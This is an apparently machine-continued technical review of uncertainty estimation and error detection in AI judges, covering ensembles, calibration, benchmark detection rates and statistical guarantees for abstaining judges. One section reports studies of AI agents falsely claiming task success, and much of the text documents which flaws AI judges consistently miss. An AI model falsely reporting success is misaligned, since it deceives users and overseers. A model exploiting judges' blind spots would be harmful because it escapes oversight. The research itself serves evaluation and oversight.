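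| Component | Origin | In a deep ensemble's epistemic estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error (bias) | No model in the class matches the truth | No |
| Estimation bias (bias) | Limited data and regularisation pull the average model away from the best one in the class | No |
| Data uncertainty (variance) | Another training set would have produced another model | No |
| Procedural uncertainty (variance) | Random starting points and the order of the training data | Yes |

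Large neural networks can approximate almost any function, so the researchers consider approximation error a minor problem in these networks. Estimation bias remains, because training on limited data requires some regularisation, which keeps a model from following its training data too closely. The researchers also list a shift between training and test data as another source of epistemic uncertainty.

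Bias does not simply disappear from the estimates. Many networks output both a prediction and a variance, and developers train them so that the variance matches the errors observed. An error counts in the same way whether it came from noise or from a wrong prediction, so on average the network's variance estimate is

E[σ̂²(x)] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))².

If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the network will estimate a variance of 0.26. Nearly all of that is the network's own error, but the standard decomposition labels it aleatoric.

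The paper's main demonstration uses artificial data, so the truth is known for every input. The inputs lie between 0 and 1. Below 0.4, the true curve oscillates rapidly and the data have hardly any noise. Above 0.4, the curve is simple and the noise is large. Correct estimates would therefore show high epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and high aleatoric uncertainty above it.

A deep ensemble of ten networks did not produce this pattern. On the left, regularisation kept the networks from recovering the curve, and they all missed it in a similar way. Because they agreed, the epistemic estimate stayed low. The aleatoric estimate was high there, although the data contained almost no noise. Anyone relying on these estimates would wrongly conclude that the region was noisy and that more knowledge would not help.

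With 100 training points, the ensemble's average epistemic variance was 0.007, while its predictions deviated from the true curve by 0.147 on average. The mean squared deviation was therefore at least 0.147², or about 0.022, which is three times the reported variance. With 500 points, the variance fell to 0.004 and the average deviation to 0.100.

To measure how much variance the ensemble missed, the researchers drew 20 separate datasets and trained ten networks on each. The variance across these networks was 0.041 for datasets of 100 points, about six times the ensemble's estimate. The results differ more across methods than the paper's text suggests. At 100 points, three of the eight methods gave variance estimates above this reference, two of them more than 50 times as high. The researchers attribute the high values to a failure to learn the data. The claim that these methods omit bias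 is better supported than the claim that they underestimate variance.

The experiment is closely parallel to the case of an AI judge with fixed features, although it concerns small networks that predict a number and the judge is a large language model that returns a verdict. If developers fit the judge's confidence to labelled outputs, the best value for the clean-looking ones is 0.95. The 35 flaws then look like random noise at a rate of 5%, and retraining the final layer from different starting points gives 0.95 every time.

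### What epistemic calibration can and cannot show

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) takes up the incompleteness argument and appears to offer more hope. It defines a stricter form of calibration for second-order predictions. Ordinary calibration requires that verdicts with an average probability of 0.794 be right 79.4% of the time. Epistemic calibration requires this separately for every pattern of probabilities that produces the average. Verdicts must be right 79.4% of the time when three judges give 0.99 and two give 0.50, and also when all five give 0.794.

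The spread therefore carries no information about the answer beyond what the average provides. If the average is 0.794, the success rate is 79.4% however much the judges disagree, so their disagreement cannot reveal a hidden bias. Hoarau presents this as an impossibility theorem, which applies only to ensembles that meet the condition. In other ensembles, disagreement can still help to predict errors, although a developer with enough labelled cases could build that information into a corrected average.

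An equivalent condition compares the ensemble's variance with the squared distance between its members and the observed success rate. Write r for the success rate among cases with the same pattern, and V for the variance of the members around their average p̄. Then

average of (r − pᵢ)² = (r − p̄)² + V.

The ensemble is epistemically calibrated if the left side equals V for every pattern. For the divided ensemble, V is 0.0576. If its verdicts are right 79.4% of the time, the left side is also 0.0576. If they are right only 60% of the time, the left side rises to 0.0953, so the ensemble is not epistemically calibrated.

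But V appears on both sides and cancels, so the condition reduces to r = p̄. The test can therefore detect a wrong average for a given pattern, but not whether the variance measures what the judges don't know. Five identical copies of the judge from population A pass because that judge is already calibrated, yet their variance is zero and they make the same 35 confident errors.

Hoarau describes the two papers as complementary. He summarizes the incompleteness position as the claim that epistemic uncertainty cannot be estimated globally because of bias, and his own as the claim that second-order models can be trusted locally if they are epistemically calibrated. The results do not conflict because they compare predictions with different quantities. Jiménez et al. measure bias against the true probability for each individual input, while Hoarau averages the true probabilities over all inputs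 that receive the same predictions.

"Locally" therefore overstates how specific the result is, because for the clean-looking outputs it covers the entire group of 700. A developer can trust that 95% of the verdicts in that group are right, which helps in deciding whether to accept the risk but not in finding the 35 that are wrong. Grouping loss measures the differences in true probability within such a group.

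Hoarau's experiments also show that a method can be well calibrated on one kind of data and poorly calibrated on another. Bayesian logistic regression, a simple method that separates two classes with a straight boundary, was almost perfectly calibrated in this sense on artificial data that suited it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was the second worst calibrated of the methods designed to produce second-order predictions. The model's own variance had not revealed the mismatch, which was found using labelled data.

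### Learning from observed errors

If variance misses bias, one remedy is to look at the errors directly. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP* (short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction), define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk. This is the gap between a model's expected loss on a case and the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve on it:

epistemic uncertainty(x) = expected loss(x) − aleatoric uncertainty(x).

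For squared error, the excess risk is (f(x) − f̂(x))², the squared distance between the prediction and the truth. It includes all systematic error, even if a retrained model would repeat that error.

To apply the method, developers first run the trained model on held-out cases with known answers and record its loss on each. They then train a second model, the error predictor, to predict this loss from the case. Finally, they subtract an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty from the predicted loss. If they have no such estimate, they can treat the predicted loss as an upper bound on the epistemic uncertainty. They can't use errors on the training cases instead, because models usually make smaller errors on cases they have already seen.

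A small example in the paper illustrates the difference. The researchers fitted a Gaussian process, a standard model that gives an uncertainty band around its predictions, to points on the left and right of a gap. In the gap, the true function went far outside the band. After they added five more points, a refitted model showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. An error predictor trained on the first model's actual errors gave much more reasonable estimates.

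If the text determines whether each clean-looking output is flawed, the excess risk for that group is 0.0475, equal to its grouping loss. The agreeing ensemble assigned the group zero epistemic uncertainty.

However, if the error predictor reads only the judge's representation, it can learn that the error rate in this group is 5%, which the judge's confidence already implied. To do better, it needs features that the judge does not use, such as the field each output comes from, if the flaws are concentrated in one field.

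The error predictor also needs labels from somebody who can see the errors. If the judge or another model with the same blind spot labels the judge's outputs, the 35 wrong verdicts enter the data as correct and the predictor learns that the group is safe. Expert labels avoid this but are expensive, and a small sample can miss the problem. If 5% of clean-looking outputs contain errors, a random sample of 20 will include none of them 36% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a sample of 100.

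When experts disagree, Lahlou and colleagues suggest estimating aleatoric uncertainty from several independent outcomes for the same input. For a judge, this would mean collecting several expert ratings of each output. The spread of the ratings shows how much of the judge's error no single expert could correct, unless the experts share a blind spot.

### How the source of uncertainty affects language models

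Most uncertainty methods for language models return one number, without separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of the uncertainty changes how well these methods work. They wrote 539 factual questions in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one that accepted any of several answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They applied 16 uncertainty methods to five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

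They scored each method by rejecting the most uncertain answers step by step and checking how quickly the quality of the rest improved. A score of 0 means the method did no better than random rejection, and 1 means it rejected answers in the ideal order. The table shows scores for four of the methods, averaged over the five models.

| Method | Missing knowledge only | Several valid answers | Vague questions added | All three versions |
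|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density (probability and agreement combined) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy (spread of meanings across samples) | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy (average improbability of sampled answers) | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |

All 16 methods did best when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty. They overestimated uncertainty when a question had several valid answers, because a model that knows N equally good answers may give each a probability of only 1/N. They underestimated it when a question was vague. The models almost never asked for clarification and instead chose one interpretation and answered it consistently, so agreement across samples was high even though the question had no determinate answer.

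The methods worked best on gaps in knowledge, which shows that models often show uncertainty when they lack the knowledge to answer. On the questions with one answer, stated confidence scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so a more capable model may detect more of its own gaps. These results don't rule out shared ignorance, however, because the score is an average over all errors. A method can score well by correctly ranking the errors where the model is uncertain, and still give high confidence to the rest.

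The experiment also tested only question answering and included no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A judge with a vague rubric might make the same mistake as the models did with vague questions, by settling on one reading of the rubric and applying it confidently, but Goloburda and colleagues did not test this.

### Choosing what to threshold

For a pass-or-fail verdict, a threshold on total uncertainty is equivalent to a threshold on confidence. Abstaining when confidence is below 0.90 is the same as abstaining when total uncertainty is above 0.469 bits. At this threshold, the divided ensemble (0.734 bits) abstains and the agreeing ensemble (0.286 bits) gives a verdict.

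A threshold on epistemic uncertainty can allow more errors than one on total uncertainty. If five identical judges assess population A, the epistemic estimate is zero for every output, including the 200 puzzling ones. The ensemble therefore never abstains and makes all 115 errors, compared with 35 under a threshold on total uncertainty. A threshold on aleatoric uncertainty can fail when only some judges are guessing. At a limit of 0.469 bits, the divided ensemble gives a verdict because its aleatoric estimate is only 0.448, even though two of its five members are guessing.

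The case for an epistemic threshold is strongest on subjective tasks. If five judges all give 0.50 because competent readers disagree about which summary is better, another reader's opinion won't settle the question. A threshold on total uncertainty would still send every such case for review, while an epistemic threshold would not. But five judges that lack the same knowledge would also all give 0.50, so to use an epistemic threshold safely, developers need some evidence that competent readers disagree, such as several human ratings per case.

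Competent mathematicians who read a whole proof should agree on whether it is valid, except where gaps in the reasoning are borderline, so judging proofs involves almost no aleatoric uncertainty. What an ensemble labels aleatoric on such a task is mostly ignorance that its members share. Subtracting it discards useful signal, so developers should use total uncertainty or, where they can afford expert labels, an error predictor.

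## How often AI judges miss flaws, and how confident they are when they do

Every uncertainty score depends on what the judge detects, so it matters how much judges miss. Researchers measure this by giving a judge outputs with known flaws and calculating the share it rejects, called the detection rate. In recent experiments, the detection rate ranged from about 10% to more than 90%, depending on the judge, the evaluated model, the kind of flaw and the wording of the prompt.

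### Stronger models make errors that are harder to detect

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, each as both a judge and a model being judged. Fourteen were open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and one was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The problems came from 12 benchmarks with known answers: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in reasoning about short texts. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the researchers drew eight of these answers, four right and four wrong where possible. The judge received the problem and one answer, without a reference solution. It wrote out its reasoning, then returned "correct" or "incorrect".

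Judges detected a much smaller share of wrong answers when the evaluated model was stronger. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers calculated these rates on problems where every model had given at least one wrong answer, so the drop does not come from the stronger model failing only on harder problems. Judges accepted most correct answers from any model, and the acceptance rate approached 100% for the strongest.

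A stronger model also makes fewer errors, but the judge's lower detection rate may cancel most of that benefit. Suppose a weak model gets 300 of 1,000 problems wrong and a strong one gets 100 wrong. If the judge detects 68% of the weak model's errors and 17% of the strong model's, it misses 96 errors from the weak model and 83 from the strong one.

The reason seems to be the kind of error each model makes. Wrong solutions by weak models often contained obvious faults, such as contradictory statements. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. When Zhou and colleagues had another AI model look for surface errors in all the solutions, it found fewer in those from more capable models.

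On harder problems, the judges rejected more correct answers, but their detection rate showed no clear trend. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so a mistake in their own solution led them to reject a correct one. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrong rejections involved such a mistake. A judge that abstained on hard problems would therefore avoid many wrong rejections. It would also miss fewer flaws, because wrong answers are more common on those problems, but it would be no better at detecting flaws in the problems it still judged.

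Better judges helped mainly on problems of medium difficulty, where the average of the acceptance and detection rates rose steadily with the judge's own ability to solve problems (correlation above 0.9). On hard mathematics problems, that average levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also used judges as filters, keeping only the answers the judge accepted. With GPT-4o as the filter, the gap in accuracy between two Gemma models shrank from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points, because the judge caught more of the weaker model's errors. For the strongest evaluated models, neither GPT-4o nor the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

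These models are well behind those of late 2026. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model, Qwen3-235B, and in models that reason at length before answering. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check with stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. Mathematical experts labelled 1,080 of the 1,860 steps correct and 780 incorrect, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake as incorrect.

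When the same three models judged these solutions, each had its highest detection rate on those by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. But detection rates did not always fall as solver strength rose. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had their lowest rates on Gemini's solutions, although GPT-5 had solved more problems completely.

The benchmark also shows how much judges differ on the same material. The paper reports the mean m and the harmonic mean h of the acceptance and detection rates, so the two rates are m ± √(m² − mh).

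| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps detected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |

The weaker judges accepted almost everything. GPT-5 did far better, with both rates at about 79% or higher. Newer models are clearly better at detecting flaws in hard proofs, but the models that write the proofs have also improved.

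### Whether a judge must be able to solve the problem

According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), AI judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. The researchers collected human correctness labels for 1,200 model responses and introduced a new benchmark of finance questions. When the judges received reference answers written by people, their agreement with the human annotators improved greatly. If judges missed flaws only in problems they could not solve, developers could predict the misses by testing the judge on the problems first.

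Reference answers can make even small models useful judges. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 judges, each with at most 14 billion parameters, and gave them the correct answer in each case. The best, Microsoft's Phi-4, judged 89.6% of 64,824 cases correctly, and a model with only 3.8 billion parameters reached 88.2%. But the top judges scored only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, even with the correct answers.

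In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) question how closely a model's ability to judge answers depends on its ability to solve the questions itself. They tested 11 judges on answers by three generally weaker models. Their initial results suggested a strong link; for example, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score (a combined measure of how well it identified correct answers) of 88.8% on questions it had solved and 32.7% on the rest.

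Most of this gap arose because the questions a judge can solve tend to be easy, so the evaluated models usually answer them correctly too. The judges were also biased towards accepting answers. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers Mistral Large 2 accepted was 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. A judge with this bias scores well wherever most answers are correct, even if it can't solve the questions itself.

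To remove this influence, the researchers calculated a partial correlation. For each question, let G be 1 if the judge solves it, J be 1 if its verdict is right, and A be 1 if the evaluated model's answer is correct. If r is the ordinary correlation between two of these, the correlation between solving and judging with A held fixed is

r(G, J | A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) · r(J, A)] / √[(1 − r(G, A)²)(1 − r(J, A)²)].

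Across 11 judges and three datasets, this value was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations and never reached 0.5. The judges often failed even when they had the necessary knowledge. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% on wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that they had solved themselves.

The link became much stronger when the judge received its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 combinations. On MMLU-Pro, this method improved the verdicts of judges that could solve more than half of the questions. Weaker judges did worse with it because their references were often wrong.

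The two papers' results are compatible. Models that solve more problems are better judges on average, as Zhou and colleagues also found. But a judge's ability to solve a particular problem is only weak evidence that it will judge an answer to it correctly, unless the prompt makes the judge use its own solution.

### Whether verifying is easier than solving

Results for AI models appear to conflict on whether checking a solution is easier than finding one, as people often assume. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own olympiad solutions. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks, which include multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems.

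Much of the conflict may come from the measures. If a share s of a model's steps is correct, the share that it judges correctly is

v = s · (acceptance rate) + (1 − s) · (detection rate).

A judge that accepts every step without checking has an acceptance rate of 1 and a detection rate of 0, so it verifies exactly as well as it solves (v = s). To do better, it only needs to detect more incorrect steps than the number of correct steps it rejects.

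Claude Sonnet 4 judges about 75% of the benchmark's steps correctly, even though it misses more than half of the incorrect ones. It accepts 97.5% of correct steps and detects 43.7% of incorrect steps, and 58% of all steps are correct. A judge that accepted every step would therefore be right 58% of the time.

Whether verifying looks harder or easier than solving can depend on the difficulty of the problems when overall accuracies are compared. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and detects 50% of wrong ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 72.5%. If it can solve 90% of the problems, verifying looks harder than solving. If it can solve only 40%, verifying looks easier, although the judge's two rates are the same. The problems in Hard2Verify were very hard for its models. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. When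 solving accuracy is that low, even a weak judge can score higher at verifying than at solving.

Both papers find that AI judges are better at accepting correct work than at rejecting incorrect work. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* also finds that models overlook small, local errors in otherwise correct solutions, and that explicit grading criteria improve their accuracy.

### Missing steps

AI judges miss some kinds of flaw much more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with explanations of moral judgements about scenes shown in an image and described in text. They took explanations that two annotators had checked, then edited each one to remove an important premise or step, add a contradiction, or invent a detail. Six AI judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then looked for errors. In a parallel study, 800 people each assessed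 one explanation.

| Flaw | Detection rates of the six AI judges | Detection rate of the human participants |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise or step | 30–68% | 39% |
| Contradiction | 70–94% | 69% |
| Invented detail | 50–88% | 66% |

A judge can point to a contradiction or an invented detail because it is in the text, but to detect an omission, the judge has to work out what the text should contain. Some omissions may also be harmless, because writers leave out steps that readers can easily supply. The edits were artificial, and mathematics has a stricter standard for a complete argument than moral judgement does.

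Similar omissions occur naturally in proofs. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 started a proof by cases and left out a case. Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open-weight judge from ByteDance, accepted both steps, while the human experts rejected them.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on omissions and little effect on the other flaws. Park and colleagues compared three prompts.

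| Prompt | Omissions detected | Flawless explanations wrongly flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General request to find errors | 31% | 20% | 11 points |
| List of possible error types | 79% | 20% | 59 points |
| Specific request to find omissions | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

With the general prompt, the judge flagged explanations with omissions only slightly more often than flawless ones. With a list of error types, it detected more than twice as many omissions with no more false alarms, so it was capable of catching many of the omissions it had originally missed. The specific request raised detection further, but the judge then also flagged half of the flawless explanations. Part of that gain came from the judge flagging explanations more readily, whether or not they were flawed.

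### False reports of success

An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, sometimes reports that it has finished a task when it has not. For instance, a customer-service agent may confirm a refund that isn't recorded in the company's database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied these false successes in tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The benchmark measures success from the final state of the database, not from the agent's report. Of 1,730 failed conversations, 616 ended with a false claim of success.

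Unlike most studies of missed flaws, this one recorded how confident its five judges were in their verdicts on the conversations. Advani converted each verdict and its confidence score into a failure score, which was the confidence score if the judge considered the task incomplete and one minus that score if it considered the task complete. Advani then tested whether false successes had higher failure scores than real successes.

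Across all judges and prompts, the highest AUROC was 0.640, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved it when the agent's closing message was missing from the record.

Giving the judges the full task specification, which contained more information than the agent had received, made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC was 0.576 with the basic prompt and 0.632 with the specification. The specification may have helped somewhat, but the comparison used only about 200 conversations, so the difference could be due to chance. Even 0.632 is poor for a judge that was given a full description of the agent's task. Advani concludes that judges have the information they need and fail to use it.

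Other evidence suggests that the input contained usable information. Advani trained simple classifiers on labelled examples, using little more than word frequencies in the agent's closing message. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside the training data. Advani had used wording in the closing messages to label the false successes, which could have made the classifiers' task easier. A second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids this problem because its labels came from a database and both judges and classifiers saw only the agent's sequence of tool calls. There, the best classifier reached 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. The judges had no labelled examples to learn from, so we can't tell from these results whether they failed to represent the warning signs or represented them without using them.

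The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. Regardless of the true outcome, they gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent confidently claimed to have completed the task than when it admitted failure. Confident wording also misled people in the experiment by Park and colleagues. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cautiously worded explanations and 40.5% of confidently worded ones.

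Developers could use the failure score to decide which conversations people should review. If they reviewed the 10% with the highest scores, they would find 13% of the false successes using the best judge and 72% using the classifier. These figures exaggerate the difference because false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test set but only 7% of the classifier's (the share reviewed, times the reported precision of 58% and 50% respectively, divided by the share found). Even a perfect score could have placed only about 22% of the false successes in the judge's set in the top 10%. The AUROC values give a fairer comparison because they do not depend on how common false successes are.

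An AUROC near 0.6 means the scores for false and real successes overlap heavily. It doesn't show whether the judge's confidence was high or low on both, but a threshold that accepts most of the real successes will also accept most of the false ones.

### Confidence when only the verdict is known

The experiments by Zhou, Pandit, Lin and their co-authors recorded only the judge's verdict, so they don't show how confident the judge was when it missed a flaw. Lin and colleagues report a measure they call overconfidence, but it is how far accepted answers outnumber correct ones and doesn't use a confidence score.

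A judge's detection rate doesn't determine how confident it is when it misses a flaw. Suppose a calibrated judge accepts 95% of correct answers and detects 17% of wrong ones, gives every acceptance the same confidence, and abstains when that confidence is below 0.90. If the evaluated model answers 10% of the problems wrongly, 8.8% of the accepted answers are wrong, so the judge's confidence in each acceptance is 0.91 and every flaw it misses becomes a confident error. If the model answers 30% wrongly, the judge's confidence is 0.73 and it abstains on every answer it would have accepted.

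This judge is equally bad at detecting flaws in both cases. It abstains in the second only because its confidence reflects how often the evaluated model is wrong. A judge that overestimates the evaluated model's accuracy would stay confident and accept the flawed answers.

Real judges' confidence is often less reliable than this, as experiments by Radharapu and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues showed. But those results combine missed flaws with wrong rejections. Judges make these two errors for different reasons, so they may be more confident when making one than the other, and an average over all wrong verdicts can hide the difference.

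### Misses that repeat across runs

A confidence score based on agreement across repeated runs cannot reveal a flaw that the judge misses every time. Park and colleagues ran a judge five times on each of 50 explanations per type of flaw. The judge identified contradictions in every run and invented details in 95.6% of runs, but omissions in only 28.4%. It missed 29 of the 50 omissions (58%) in all five runs.

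Chance alone would have produced far fewer repeated misses. If the judge had a 28.4% chance of detecting each omission in each run, it would miss (1 − 0.284)⁵, or about 19%, of the omissions in all five runs. The actual figure was three times as high. For the 21 omissions that it found at least once, it detected them in about 68% of runs. So the judge could usually detect some omissions and may have been almost unable to detect others.

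Agreement between runs would help with part of the first group, because runs that disagree lower the confidence score. It would give little or no warning about the 29 omissions that the judge never identified. The judge had to name the type of flaw, so in some of these runs it may have noticed a problem but classified it wrongly. Fewer than 29 omissions could therefore have received five verdicts of "no error".

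Majority voting over repeated runs can also make a judge miss a flaw more often. If a judge detects a flaw in 30% of its runs, a majority of five independent runs will detect it only 16% of the time. With more runs, the majority becomes more likely to match the verdict the judge gives most often, so voting helps only if the judge detects the flaw in more than half of its runs.

Pandit and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, 4 to 16 times at a low level of reasoning and took a vote, but the result was hardly better than a single run. This could mean that the runs rarely differed, or that the vote corrected some steps and got about as many others wrong.

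Longer reasoning within one run worked much better than repeated short runs. At the highest reasoning level, the harmonic mean of acceptance and detection rates rose from 59.7% to 70.9% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61.5% to 74.6% for the larger gpt-oss-120B. The researchers suggest that checking a proof is a sequential task, so spending more time on each step helps more than several hurried readings. Under the representation argument, longer reasoning can change what the judge extracts from a proof, while repeated short runs may keep extracting the same things.

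## What a statistical guarantee for an abstaining judge covers

Developers can limit how often an abstaining judge is wrong even if they don't know which flaws it misses. They collect human labels for a sample of cases, count the judge's errors at different confidence thresholds, and choose a threshold at which the error rate is reliably low. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduces such a procedure for judges that choose the better of two answers.

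The user picks a tolerated error rate α and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure returns a threshold λ for which

P(verdict agrees with humans | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

The condition after the bar restricts the claim to cases where the judge gives a verdict, so α is a limit on selective risk. "Agrees with humans" means the judge prefers the same answer as most of the raters. The probability 1 − δ is over the random draw of labelled cases used to set the threshold. With δ = 0.1, up to one in ten such samples may lead to a threshold that is too lenient.

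### From simulated annotators to a threshold

The confidence score comes from a method called simulated annotators. The prompt shows the judge a few choices that one real annotator made, and the judge predicts which of two new answers this person would prefer. The judge repeats this for several annotators, typically five, and the system averages the predicted probabilities. If four simulated annotators give answer A a probability of 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.2, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.76.

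Compared with using token probability, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Most of the improvement did not depend on the annotators' actual preferences. With random labels on the examples in the prompt, the calibration error still fell to 0.113 and the AUROC rose to 0.705. Most of the improvement seems to have come from averaging over varied prompts.

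To set the threshold, Jung and colleagues used a calibration set of 500 cases with human labels in their two main experiments. For each candidate threshold, they counted the n cases on which the judge would answer and the k cases among these on which it disagreed with the human label. The observed error rate k/n may be low by luck, so they calculated an upper bound on the true rate:

R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

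R⁺ is the highest true error rate at which k or fewer errors would still occur with probability at least δ. The threshold passes if R⁺ ≤ α. If α and δ are both 0.10 and the judge answers 200 calibration cases, the threshold passes with 14 errors and fails with 15, so the observed error rate has to be 7% or lower to certify a limit of 10%. Even a judge with no errors needs at least 22 answered cases, because a judge with a true error rate of 10% would get 21 in a row right 10.9% of the time, which is more than δ.

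The researchers tested thresholds in a fixed order from strict to lenient and kept the last one before the first failure. Testing many thresholds normally increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck, but the fixed order prevents this. The procedure can keep a threshold with a true error rate above α only if the strictest such threshold passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

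The full system applies the procedure to three judges in a row. A cheap judge answers if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the case to a more expensive one. Each judge has its own threshold and is allowed a failure probability of δ/3, so the three total at most δ.

### Coverage and success rates

Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, models from 2023–2024, as judges. They tested these judges on TL;DR, which contains paired summaries of online posts, and ChatArena, which contains paired chatbot answers to real users. They repeated each experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases and recorded how often agreement on the test cases reached the target.

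| Method | TL;DR, target 0.90: coverage | Target reached | ChatArena, target 0.85: coverage | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers every case | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 answers if its confidence is at least the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold based on the observed error rate k/n | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, threshold based on the upper bound R⁺ | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

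With δ = 0.1, the full method should meet the target at least 90% of the time, and it did on both datasets. A threshold based on the observed error rate gave similar coverage but missed the target about half the time. Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value almost always failed on ChatArena, where that confidence was far too high.

Newer judges would probably answer more cases, but the guarantee doesn't require a good judge. It works with almost any confidence score, provided that errors tend to become more common as the threshold falls. A poor score only reduces the share of cases the judge answers. A developer can therefore obtain a valid guarantee for a judge that cannot detect a whole class of flaws.

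### Flaws that the human raters also miss

The guarantee concerns agreement with human raters, so if the judge and the raters overlook the same flaw, the case counts as a success. One example in the paper compares two answers to the question of who Nikola Tesla was. The short answer is "A great electrical engineer". The long one refers to Tesla as a woman and credits Tesla with discovering alternating current. All the raters preferred the long answer, and so did Mistral-7B. Their choice is defensible because the long answer is more informative, but the agreement doesn't show that anyone noticed the errors.

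Such cases could be common where flaws are hard to see. Human participants in the experiment by Park and colleagues detected only 39% of missing premises or steps. If people like them labelled a calibration set, they would mark most incomplete explanations as sound, and a judge that accepted those explanations would appear to be right.

If experts supply the labels instead, such as mathematicians for the forty-page proof, the same statistics guarantee agreement with those experts.

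### A limit on the average error rate

The limit α applies to all accepted cases together, not to each type of case. Suppose α is 15% and a judge gives verdicts on 1,000 cases, so it can disagree with human labels on up to 150 of them. If one type of flaw occurs in 50 of the 1,000 cases, the judge can miss it every time and still stay within the limit, as long as it makes no more than 100 errors on the other 950.

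The same happens with population A, in which 35 of the 700 clean-looking outputs are flawed. At α = 0.10 and with 500 labelled cases, the procedure would almost always reject the threshold of 0.60, where the true error rate is 11.5%, and accept 0.90, where it is 4.4%. The guarantee would hold, since 4.4% is well below the 10% limit, but all 35 confident errors would remain.

Developers could ask for a separate guarantee for each type of flaw, but this takes many labels. To certify an error rate of at most 10% for a type that makes up 5% of accepted cases, they need at least 22 examples of it, which means labelling about 440 accepted cases, and the judge must get all 22 right. Developers must also know that a type of flaw exists before they can count it separately.

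### Which cases the judge declined

Jung and colleagues checked whether their system abstained for sensible reasons. They sampled 600 cases from ChatArena and recruited 21 annotators with university degrees who had passed a qualification test. Three to five of them rated each case. The share of raters who chose the more popular answer averaged 0.815 on cases where the system had abstained and 0.902 on cases it had accepted. Neither the difference in length between the two answers nor their overlap in wording explained the abstentions.

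So the system tended to abstain on cases where people disagreed, which is roughly what aleatoric uncertainty means. The tendency was moderate, because the two groups overlapped heavily. The more popular answer's share of the votes had a standard deviation of about 0.18 in one group and 0.16 in the other. The average of 0.815 is also closer to chance than it looks, because the more popular answer always gets at least half the votes. If raters chose at random, its average share would be 0.75 with three raters and 0.69 with five.

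This result is encouraging for subjective comparisons, where the main risk is that the judge takes a side in a real disagreement. It is less relevant to a flaw that the judge doesn't represent, because the same model produces all the simulated annotators' votes. The experiments did not test whether the system abstained on such flaws.

### When the evaluated model changes

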